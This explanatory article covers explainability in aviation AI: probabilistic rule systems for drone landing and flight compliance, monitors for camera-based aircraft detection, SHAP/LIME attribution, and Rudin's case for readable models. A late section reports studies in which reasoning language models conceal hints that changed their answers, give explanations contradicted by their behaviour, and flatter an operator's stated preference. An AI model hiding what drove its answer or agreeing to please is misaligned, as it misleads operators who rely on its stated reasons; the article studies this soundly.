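Adding up the probabilities of the three ways of proving "unsafe" would be easier, but the total, 0.35, is too high because it counts a patch with both people and water twice. The error is much larger in an example from Kimmig and colleagues, where two points can be connected by a direct link, with a probability of 0.9, or by a detour, with a probability of 0.4. The sum is 1.3, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct answer is 0.94. Correcting for the overlap can take a lot of computing, since even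 a network with a few dozen links may contain a million paths between two points.

Programs therefore take shortcuts, and a common one is to keep only the k most probable proofs. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, present a language for joining neural networks to rules in which k is 1 by default. A simpler method, which *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) uses with the same language, adds the probabilities and caps the total at 1. For the landing patch, the methods give different answers:

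| Method | Probability that the patch is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Add the proofs, up to a limit of 1 | 0.35 |
| Exact calculation | 0.316 |
| Keep the two strongest proofs | 0.28 |
| Keep only the strongest proof | 0.20 |

Leaving out proofs can only lower the calculated probability of a conclusion, so when the conclusion is a hazard, this shortcut can underestimate the danger. If the drone calculates safety as one minus the hazard, the patch scores 0.8 instead of 0.684. A drone that requires a score of at least 0.75 to land would land there when it shouldn't.

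*Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) explains that proofs of a conclusion give a lower limit on its probability, while proofs of its opposite give an upper limit. The water alone gives the hazard a probability of at least 0.2. The one proof of "safe" has a probability of 0.684, so the hazard's probability is at most 0.316. A display could expose the error by showing "20% to 32%", which would make clear to the operator that the lower figure is incomplete.

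Even the exact answer depends on the coin tosses being independent, and facts from a single image often aren't. The probability of a hazard would be 0.2 if people and steep slopes occurred only where there was also water, and 0.35 if no two of the three ever occurred together. If a programmer knows the cause of a connection, such as glare that makes the network wrong about several things at once, they can add that cause as another fact.

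### Why split the task?

Separating perception from reasoning can make learning much easier. Li and colleagues tested this on a small maze game in which a character has to reach a flag without meeting an enemy. A neural network that chose moves directly from the screen succeeded 84.9% of the time after 50,000 training games. In the Scallop version, a network only identified what was in each square, and written rules found a path without enemies. This version succeeded 99.4% of the time after 50 training games.

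The Scallop version learned from the results of its games, without anyone labelling the enemies in the images. This saves a lot of work, but it makes a fact's name a less reliable guide to what the fact means. Because training rewards good moves, a network could in principle learn an "enemy" fact that leads to good moves without reliably marking enemies. The rules would still look clear to anyone reading them. Training the network separately on labelled images reduces this risk.

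### NeuroSymLand: choosing a landing site

NeuroSymLand, a system for drones, follows the same pattern as the landing example. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail, and *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a revised account with the same main results.

A small neural network, trained on labelled drone images, assigns each pixel to a category such as grass, water, person or roof. Ordinary software then groups the pixels into regions, estimates properties such as area and flatness, and works out which regions are near, next to or inside each other. The result is a scene graph in which each region is a node and each spatial relation is a link, both with probabilities attached.

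Scallop then applies the safety rules to the graph. Paved ground, dirt and grass count as possible landing surfaces. A surface is safe unless a hazard rule applies, for example because water or a tree is nearby, a car is on it or a building is next to it. The program keeps only the strongest proofs, so it can understate a hazard in the way described above. A site must also stay free of hazards over several camera frames. The software then ranks the remaining sites according to the mission, giving more weight to being close to the person in need on a rescue flight and to being close to the drone in an emergency landing.

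OpenAI's o3, a language model, drafted the rules before any flight, using scene graphs from 72 images of landing sites. Experts reviewed the sites that the draft rules accepted or rejected, along with a short summary of the rules responsible. They described any problems in plain language, and o3 revised the rules, usually in no more than two rounds. In flight, the drone runs the approved rules unchanged and doesn't use a language model.

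The researchers tested the system on 72 other scenes in a flight simulator, including streets, parks and construction sites, all in the same default weather. A choice counted as safe if the landing point lay inside an area that people had marked as safe. For the safe choices, the last two columns give the median and 20th percentile of the distance from the landing point to the nearest obstacle.

| System | Scenes where it chose a site | Safe | Unsafe | Median distance (pixels) | Closest fifth (pixels) |
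|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 72 | 61 | 11 | 120 | 28 |
| NeuroSymLand with handwritten yes-or-no rules | 71 | 58 | 13 | 105 | 41 |
| PEACE (model trained on images and text) | 72 | 57 | 15 | 84 | 42 |
| SegOpticalFlow (uses movement between images) | 63 | 53 | 10 | 159 | 51 |
| SafeUAV (small neural network) | 72 | 47 | 25 | 74 | 18 |
| LLMExplain (picks a site and writes a reason) | 72 | 37 | 35 | 52 | 13 |

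NeuroSymLand found the most safe sites, but its small lead over the closest systems is weak evidence that it is better. It beat the version with yes-or-no rules by three scenes. Even if it won every scene where the two differed, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in four. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the yes-or-no version has handwritten rules and no probabilities. PEACE and SafeUAV produce maps of safe ground instead of a landing point, so the researchers used the centre of the largest safe area. This may have put the two systems at a disadvantage, since the centre of a curved area can lie outside it.

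For people on the ground, the number of unsafe sites a system chooses matters more than the number of safe ones it finds. NeuroSymLand chose a site in every scene, and 11 of those sites were unsafe. SegOpticalFlow chose no site in nine scenes and an unsafe one in 10, so it made one fewer unsafe choice but also found fewer safe sites. This more cautious system might be better for a drone with enough battery to look elsewhere.

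Processing one image on a small onboard computer took about 1.04 seconds. The neural network and the scene graph took most of that time, and the rules took only 0.02 seconds. These hardware tests used recorded simulator images, and the researchers have not yet tested the system in real flight or in scenes with much movement.

Neither paper measured whether the system helps people understand its choices. The evidence that it does is a case study of one scene, a skateboard park, with a record of which rules rejected possible sites. The rule about nearby people applied in nine frames, the rules about obstacles and walls in four each, and the vegetation rule in one. An engineer could use this record to find a rule that is too strict. But the researchers did not ask anyone to predict the system's next choice or spot a bad one, so the study doesn't show that a drone operator would do better with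 the record than without it.

### Flight rules on an uncertain map

The same combination can help a drone obey the law. Probabilistic Mission Design (ProMis) estimates the chance that a drone would comply with the flight rules at each point on a map. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2024) presents the basic method. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) adds neural networks that detect changes since the map was made and translate an operator's requests into rules.

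Public maps can be wrong by several metres. ProMis therefore makes many randomly shifted copies of the map, measures the distance from a point to the nearest road in each, and calculates the average and standard deviation. Suppose these are 18 and 2 metres, and the drone must stay more than 15 metres from any road. If the errors follow a bell curve, the drone has a 93% chance of complying at that point. If the point also has an independent 25% chance of being over a crowd, which European rules for low-risk drones forbid, the chance of obeying both rules falls to 70%. An operator can see which rule accounts for most of the risk.

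These percentages apply to single points, and combining them into a figure for a whole route is difficult. If the errors are independent, a route through 100 points with a 99% chance of compliance at each has a 37% chance of compliance along its whole length. If a single shift of the whole map causes all the errors, that chance could be close to 99%.

ProMis also lacks a model of how accurately the drone flies. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, add one. Their system, CoCo, is a piece of flight software that uses the same kind of rules together with a neural network that has learned from test flights how far the drone strays from its planned position at different speeds, headings and control settings. The researchers call this the drone's "self-doubt". CoCo averages the chance of compliance over all the places where the drone might really be:

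P(compliance, given doubt) = ∫ P(compliance at x) × P(drone is really at x) dx

Suppose a planned path passes 0.2 metres from a block, and the drone must stay at least 0.1 metres away. At low speed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the chance that the drone keeps this distance is about 98%. The chance falls to 69% at high speed, where the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, so CoCo may slow down or take another path.

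The researchers tested this with a palm-sized drone flying over coloured blocks. It had to avoid red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and slow down over green ones. Each system flew 45 times, 15 at each of three speeds. The drone crashed 11 times with ProMis, always at the highest speed, and never with CoCo. CoCo's result is still consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 7%, and CoCo had learned its uncertainty estimates from the same type of drone that it flew in the test.

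Both systems had the same written rules, so the improvement came from the learned part. That part is opaque, but an engineer can easily check its output by comparing the predicted position errors with the actual errors in a new flight.

### A physical model with a learned correction

CoCo corrects the assumption that the drone will fly exactly where the plan puts it. Engineers can apply the same idea to a physical model that is roughly right:

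forecast = physical model + learned correction

Suppose equations based on an aircraft's thrust, weight and drag predict a climb of 2,000 feet a minute. On a warm day, a network trained on past flights might subtract 150 feet a minute because aircraft of this type usually climb that much more slowly in warm weather. Over five minutes, the correction lowers the forecast climb from 10,000 feet to 9,250. A controller can see both numbers, and a large correction is a sign that something unusual is happening or that the network is wrong.

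Engineers can also limit the network's correction. If they cap it at 300 feet a minute in either direction, the forecast climb must be between 8,500 and 11,500 feet. If another aircraft will cross 13,000 feet above the starting level, the forecast keeps the two at least 1,500 feet apart, so the network cannot change the conclusion that they are separated. If the other aircraft will cross 10,000 feet above the starting level, the conclusion may depend on the network, and the controller has reason to be careful. The cap limits only the forecast, and a real aircraft with a failing engine may climb far more slowly than either part of the model allows.

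This design works best when the physical model is accurate and the learned correction is small. In the circuit model described earlier, a network supplies the entire effect of the resistance, so the user learns much less from the split between physics and network.

### Guarding a detector against unfamiliar input

A system can also apply a physical model after the learned one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a study of such a system by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021. The system uses a camera on the nose of an aircraft to find other aircraft, including those without the transponders that TCAS II needs. A neural network detects aircraft in individual images. Conventional software then links the detections over time, and can use a model of how aircraft move to fill gaps and reject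 brief false detections.

This filtering works well for random errors. If the network misses an aircraft in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it will miss five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. But a dark helicopter against a dark hillside may be hard to see in every image, and five misses in a row could be nearly as common as one. Cima and colleagues warn that such persistent errors violate the assumptions behind the usual filtering methods.

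Persistent errors are more likely when the input differs from the training data, so the design includes a monitor for unfamiliar input. The monitor can check conditions such as altitude and time of day against the range the system was designed for. It can also check the image for unusual brightness or contrast. It is better to check each part of the image separately, because glare may hide an aircraft in one corner while the average for the whole image looks normal. Software that adjusts every image to a standard brightness can make this check unreliable, because a very dark image will then pass even though the detail lost in the dark is still missing.

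A more powerful monitor uses another neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and tries to rebuild it. If it was trained on ordinary images, it should rebuild an unusual one badly. But the autoencoder is also opaque, and its errors need testing too. None of these checks can prove that an image is familiar. An image with normal brightness, taken at a normal height and hour, may still show a type of aircraft absent from the training images.

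Some engineers propose pairing an untrusted network with a simple monitor that switches to a safe backup when it detects danger. Cima and colleagues doubt that this works in general. Recognising danger may be as hard as the network's original task, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as a taxiing one can. Even a perfect monitor would only detect that the network had failed, and the task would remain undone. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different safeguard, rules based on aviation regulations that block unsafe actions while a network is learning. The survey found that aviation research on combining learned models with explicit reasoning is fragmented, with unsolved problems in scaling up, robustness and meeting aviation standards.

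The safety assessment by Cima and colleagues classes a complete loss of traffic detection as minor if the system warns the pilots. Without a warning, the same failure is major, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course. These classes assume that pilots look out of the window as carefully as they would without the system, but this becomes less likely the better the system works.

### A valid proof from a false fact

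In every one of NeuroSymLand's 11 unsafe choices, Qian and colleagues found errors by the neural network. In one scene, it labelled concrete as gravel (the 2025 paper has water) and labelled a group of pipes as paved ground. The published rules accept paved ground as a landing surface but not gravel or water, so they ruled out the good site and allowed the bad one. The record of such a decision might read:

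```
Region 7 is safe to land on
|-- it is a landing surface
|     |-- it is paved (camera network, 93%)
|-- no hazard rule applies
      |-- no person, water or obstacle nearby (camera network)
```

Each step follows correctly from the one below it, but region 7 is actually a group of pipes, and a reader who checks only the logic will miss the error. The record may be more misleading than a bare "land here" instruction, because its neatness suggests that the whole decision has been checked.

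The rules can compensate for some errors. In another test scene, the network wrongly marked small patches of ground as water, but NeuroSymLand still found a safe site by weighing other evidence. It had no such evidence against the pipes, because nearly all its facts came from the same image.

Objects the network misses are harder to spot than objects it labels wrongly. In the skateboard park, the record shows zero for the rules about dogs, cars and bicycles, which could mean that the park had none or that the network missed them.

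The probabilities may also be wrong. Cima and colleagues note that the outputs of modern neural networks look like probabilities but are often badly calibrated. In the landing example, suppose people are present in 30% of the cases where the network gives a probability of 10%. The hazard is then 0.47, not 0.316, even though the program's arithmetic is correct. Engineers can often correct this by using separate test data to adjust the network's outputs, but the adjustment may fail when conditions change.

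Showing the operator the evidence for the uncertain step is the most useful way to expose it. Cima and colleagues suggest showing a zoomed-in picture of each aircraft that the camera system detects. A pilot can recognise an aircraft at a glance without knowing how the network found it, and an operator could spot the pipes just as quickly in a picture of region 7. A picture is less useful for showing that something is absent. One of the study's own images contains a helicopter that takes up a single pixel, and enlarging it would not make the helicopter recognisable. For "no person nearby", a display could instead give the share of people that the detector misses at this height and in this light, if engineers have measured it.

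As with the heat sensor in the cargo hold, the system can also calculate which check would change the conclusion most. In the landing example, ruling out water would lower the hazard from 0.316 to 0.145, while ruling out people would lower it to 0.24 and ruling out a steep slope to 0.28, so the operator should check for water first.

However, this ranking depends on the network's own probabilities, so it gives low priority to facts that the network is confidently wrong about, such as paved ground, which it gave a probability of 93%. Catching those errors requires another source of information, such as a laser sensor that measures the shape of the surface or a map that shows a pipe yard where the network detected a car park.

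## Explaining an opaque model after it has decided

Some monitoring systems consist only of a trained model that predicts well, with no rules to display or probabilities to itemise. Engineers can leave the model unchanged and run a second program that probes it and produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output made after the model has produced it. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) describes at least eight such methods. Depending on the method, the operator gets a score for each input, a simpler model, a picture, or a similar case with a different outcome. The main worry about all of them is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output.

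### Sharing out a predicted delay

Suppose a model predicts that a flight will take off 30 minutes late, in bad weather, from a congested airport. To find out how much each factor contributed, engineers run the model again without one or both of them:

| Bad weather | Congestion | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 minutes |
| Yes | No | 15 minutes |
| No | Yes | 10 minutes |
| Yes | Yes | 30 minutes |

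If weather comes first, it adds 10 minutes, because the prediction rises from 5 to 15. If congestion is already there, weather adds 20, because the prediction rises from 10 to 30. A popular method called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) considers every order in which the factors could come in and gives each factor its average effect. This average is the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members:

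φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. Here n is the number of factors, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before factor i. With two factors it is always ½:

weather = ½ × (15 − 5) + ½ × (30 − 10) = 15

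congestion = ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (30 − 15) = 10

The credits and the starting 5 minutes add up to 30. Weather alone adds only 10 minutes and congestion alone only 5, so the other 10 minutes appear only when both are present, perhaps because a busy airport has no spare capacity when a storm closes a runway. SHAP splits those 10 minutes equally between weather and congestion, which hides the interaction. A model in which weather always adds 15 minutes and congestion always adds 10 would get the same credits. Software can report interactions separately, but a model with 42 inputs has 861 possible pairs.

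The credits can also mislead someone who wants to act on them. If the congestion cleared, the prediction would fall by 15 minutes, from 30 to 15, but SHAP credits congestion with only 10. Air traffic managers can reduce congestion but can't change the weather, so knowing how far the prediction would fall is more useful to them than knowing the credit.

Removing a factor is easy in the table, but a real model trained on 42 inputs can't run on 41. The software has to fill the gap with values from other flights, which may create combinations that never occur, such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky. The results of SHAP and similar methods can depend heavily on inputs that rise and fall together, according to Islam, Weber and colleagues in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. The calculation also grows quickly with the number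 of inputs. Forty-two inputs form about 4.4 trillion sets, so SHAP usually has to approximate. A version for decision trees can save work by using their structure.

### Simpler models that imitate the opaque one

A surrogate is a readable model that engineers train to reproduce an opaque model's outputs. They might run 100,000 flights through a neural network, record its predictions and fit a small decision tree to them. They then measure how often the tree agrees with the network, but a high rate can be misleading. If the network proposes a turn in 2% of cases, a surrogate that never proposes one will agree with it 98% of the time but reproduce none of the turns, which are the cases the controller cares about.

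LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum. The copies closest to the real case count the most. *An Explainable Stacked Ensemble Model for Static Route-Free Estimation* (2022), which uses LIME to explain predicted arrival times to people such as taxi passengers, gives the rule for choosing the formula:

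ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, x is the case being explained, and g is a candidate from G, the set of simple models. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity.

The four predictions for the delayed flight show how much LIME's explanation depends on πₓ. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum is 2.5 minutes, plus 15 for weather and 10 for congestion. These credits match SHAP's, but the total is 27.5 minutes, while the model predicted 30. If the case with neither factor is too distant to count, the credits become 20 and 15, and the formula implies that a flight with neither factor would leave 5 minutes early. Both results correctly follow LIME's rule, but the operator sees only one and cannot tell which definition of "near" produced it.

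Similar gaps appear in real data. In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, to predict delays using 5.9 million records of European flights from summer 2019. On 158,147 test records, SHAP's credits added up to the model's prediction almost exactly, while LIME's missed it by 8.6 minutes on average. Yet LIME ranked the inputs about as well as SHAP. On agreement with a readable model of the same data, where 1 is perfect, LIME scored 0.82 and SHAP 0.81, so someone who only wanted the main cause of a delay might never notice the difference.

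An exact total is a low standard, since SHAP's credits for the delayed flight add up perfectly and still don't show the interaction. Researchers often don't check even the total. Islam and colleagues cite a review which found that 81% of works describing a machine-learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of the explanations.

### Counterfactuals and heat maps

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the two airliners, it might be "no alert if the forecast gap were 5 miles instead of 4". For the delayed flight, it might be "15 minutes late if there were no congestion". Software can check either statement by running the model on the altered case, so a counterfactual can be exactly true of the model, while a surrogate only approximates it.

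Choosing a counterfactual is difficult because every output has many, and the one that changes the input least may be useless to the operator, for example if it changes only the airline or the day of the week. The altered case may also be unlike anything in the training data. The counterfactual would then still describe the model correctly, but it may be wrong about what would happen at the airport.

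For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the pixels with the most influence on the output. A heat map for the drone that mistook a group of pipes for paved ground might well have highlighted the pipes, without showing why the network took them for pavement. Cynthia Rudin gives an example in which heat maps for a photograph of a husky look almost the same whether the software is explaining the label "husky" or the label "flute". (The coloured zones in ARTIMATION's conflict-resolution trial, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) call a heat map in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, are something else: they mark routes that a search program actually tried.)

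### What controllers thought of the delay charts

ARTIMATION also asked controllers about explanations of take-off delays. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Jmoona, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP, LIME and DALEX. DALEX is a software package whose best-known method adds the factors one at a time in a single order. For the flight above, that method would attribute 10 minutes to weather and 15 to congestion if it added weather first, but 20 to weather and 5 to congestion if it added congestion first. The order is a software setting, so changing it could change which factor a controller sees as the main cause.

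All three methods used the same kind of chart, with red bars for factors that added to the delay, green bars for factors that reduced it and a blue bar for the total. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the controllers found DALEX more usable and preferred it, but they criticised all three for failing to convey the "operational relevance" of the chosen factors.

The controllers were objecting to the factors themselves, so a better way of dividing credit among them would not answer that complaint. A model's inputs are whatever its developers had data for and found predictive. A bar reading "Thursday: +4 minutes" could describe the model accurately and still give a controller nothing to check or do. A bar for the aircraft's late arrival from its previous flight is much more useful, because the controller can find out where that aircraft is. Developers could choose inputs with controllers before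 training, or at least group dozens of inputs under a few causes that controllers recognise.

Jmoona and colleagues concluded that the methods mimic how the models reach their predictions. Their user evaluation covered acceptability and usability, so it doesn't show whether the charts would help controllers spot bad predictions. In CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, the project's coordinator puts the prototype's accuracy at 90%, but that figure means little without knowing how many minutes off a predicted delay could be and still count as accurate.

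Users in another study had similarly mixed reactions. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants found LIME helpful for understanding a prediction in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP in 82. Without an explanation, they felt they understood the prediction in only 7 of 200 cases. The explanations clearly helped, but in fewer than half of the cases. People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't.

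### A route learned by trial and error

SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, but software that steers an aircraft makes a long series of choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, first published as a conference chapter in 2025, tests a simple way to explain such software. A single simulated aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step, a neural network estimates the long-term reward, Q, of turning 5 degrees left, flying straight or turning 5 degrees right, and the aircraft takes the option with the highest value. In training, the network earned up to 200 points for reaching the target and lost 200 for entering the zone.

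The explanation measures how much the highest of the three values would change if one input, s, changed slightly:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

A bar chart shows the result for six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. In the sample flight, the aircraft reaches the target without entering the zone. The bars for the zone's coordinates peak between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft skirts the zone. From then on, the distance to the target has the largest bar.

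A controller would expect that pattern, but it is weak evidence that the network chooses sensibly. The zone never moved during training, so the network could not learn what a different position would mean, and its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates reveals little about how it avoids the zone. Moving the zone and checking whether the aircraft still goes round it would be a better test.

The formula also explains the wrong quantity. Suppose being a mile further east raises the value of a left turn from 50 to 60 and that of a right turn from 40 to 50. The aircraft's position then has a high saliency, but the extra mile doesn't affect the choice, because the left turn is worth 10 points more either way. To find out why the aircraft turned left rather than right, engineers should measure what changes the gap between the two values.

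The chapter describes one flight by one aircraft and gives no success rate. It reports no test with controllers, so its claim that such charts build trust is still unproven. It leaves more realistic traffic and other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, to future work.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

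This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against counterfactuals, because "15 minutes late if there were no congestion" is a true but incomplete account of the model. Even so, an operator who has only a few true statements about a model is still far from being able to check it.

Engineers usually defend black boxes by arguing that readable models are less accurate. Cantero and colleagues assume this trade-off exists and tell developers always to consider it. Rudin calls it a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 items of information, but Rudin and colleagues found that a few rules using only age, sex and the number of previous offences were about as accurate on data from a county in Florida. Rudin also argues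 that a very large number of different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though one may not exist for a particular task.

The flight delay data that Ahmed and colleagues used provide a test from aviation. Besides XGBoost, the researchers built a case-based model, which finds the three most similar past flights and averages their delays. A controller could look at those three flights and object that one left during a strike. The researchers had planned to use this model only as a readable counterpart to XGBoost, but it was more accurate. On the 67,495 test records with the smallest errors, its average error was 0.52 minutes, compared with 2.72 for XGBoost.

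The comparison may have favoured the case-based model, however. XGBoost was trained on flights between May and August and tested on flights in September and October. The case-based model was tested by leaving out one record at a time, so the similar flights it found may have included others delayed by the same storm on the same day. Its measure of similarity was also based on XGBoost's estimates of how important each input was. The result is still some evidence against the assumption that a readable model must be worse, but it would be more convincing if both models had been tested in the same way.

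Rudin accepts that readable models can be harder to build, since they may need more computation and more help from experts in the field. They can also become unreadable as they grow. Most people can follow four rules, but few could follow a decision tree with 500 branches or check a similarity score that weighs 42 inputs.

Images are the hardest case for her argument. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about pixels comes close to the accuracy of a neural network. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues presented a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the wing or beak, with parts of training pictures, and can show which parts it matched. In tests on 200 species, it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, though combining several of the part-matching networks made up much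 of the loss. Ahmed and colleagues cite a more encouraging example, in which a readable model for mammograms became more accurate after researchers brought it into line with medical knowledge.

But these models still use an ordinary neural network to determine which parts of two pictures are alike. They are gray boxes because people can see which parts were matched but not how the network calculated their similarity. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make the bird network match a head with a belly.

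A loss of 3.5 percentage points means 350 extra errors in every 10,000 decisions. For the readable model to lead to fewer errors overall, its operators would have to use the explanations to catch more than 350 errors they would otherwise have missed, without rejecting too many correct answers. If they can't do this, London's argument for relying on tested accuracy applies. Rudin's advice is much easier to follow for delays, flight paths and other data that already come as meaningful numbers. Developers working with such data should at least have to show that a readable model performs worse before they choose an opaque one.

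### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary English, which most operators will find easier to use than a bar chart. Models trained for reasoning also write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces both by predicting what text comes next, and nothing in that process guarantees that either is an accurate account of how it reached its answer, even though a chain of thought looks like one.

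Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as someone's opinion about the answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of chains that acknowledged this ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9% for hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone and 35.5% for hints that encouraged it to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

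Operators may see even fewer of these admissions, because a busy operator will probably read only the final answer. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The large differences between models are still a good reason to test each model separately rather than assume a new one will behave like the last.

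Planted hints are artificial, but Young cites 2025 research by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too. Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even an unacknowledged helpful hint could cause trouble in a control room. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on a note in the previous shift's log without mentioning it. An operator who has read the same log may take the diagnosis as independent confirmation and so count one piece of evidence twice.

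*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a different test, which removes one step of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model whose written reasoning is faithful in mathematics will also be faithful in medicine.

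A step in a model's stated reasoning can be unnecessary without being false. The model may be able to work out a missing step, just as a controller can skip a line of familiar arithmetic. But if the answer stays the same whichever step is removed, an operator who checks every step learns less about the answer than it seems.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

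gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if observers predict 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of the 30 percentage points they were missing, or 30%. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two details, and five other language models as the observers. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some real information about how the model decides, beyond a plausible story.

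However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to let the car drive on, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting an explanation that had seemed reasonable on its own.

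In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that human observers also predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions better after reading its explanation of its answer to a related question. When language models acted as the observers, a justification written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. The stronger observer gained less because it already predicted well without explanations. Operators who have worked with a system for years may also gain less.

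### Using a reason that may not be the real one

Predicting a model's behaviour is useful in training, or when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a system. During a shift, the operator needs to know whether a particular piece of advice is right, and none of these tests measured that. The safest approach is to treat a stated reason as a justification and check its factual claims, such as that a right turn will take one aircraft well behind the other. If the reason is only that the turn "fits the overall traffic situation", the controller has nothing to check and should give the reason no weight.

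This approach can't reveal an influence that the model leaves out of its explanation. A controller who types "I'd rather turn the northern aircraft, what do you think?" may get agreement and three sound geometrical reasons, even though the model would have recommended turning the other aircraft if the controller hadn't expressed a preference. Operators can partly protect themselves by asking for advice before they give an opinion. Software could also run the question twice, with and without the opinion, and warn the operator if the answer changes. This check, which uses Young's test as a safeguard, works even if the model's explanation is unfaithful.

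Developers can also use ordinary software for the reasoning instead of the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model only translates a question into a computer program or a set of logical rules, and the software then works out the answer. The steps shown on the screen are therefore the ones that produced the answer. The translation can still be wrong, as when a speech monitor misunderstands a pilot, and many questions are too open-ended to translate. But an operator can compare a short set of rules with the original question more easily than they can work out what happened inside the model.

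## Presenting a proposed decision to the person who must act

Eight licensed air traffic controllers in four countries said they would want explanations from an AI system most when they had a report to write, and least when the system proposed what they would have done anyway. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed each controller for two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector where an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of the other. The researchers then described 11 goals a controller might have in that situation and asked whether each would require an explanation.

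All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report, seven for talking to a supervisor and six for learning from the system. Six also wanted to know why the system had treated two similar-looking conflicts differently. Only four wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advisory. One controller saw little use for an explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another thought one could completely change the decision. When the advisory matched their own view, seven wanted no explanation and the eighth wanted one only on request.

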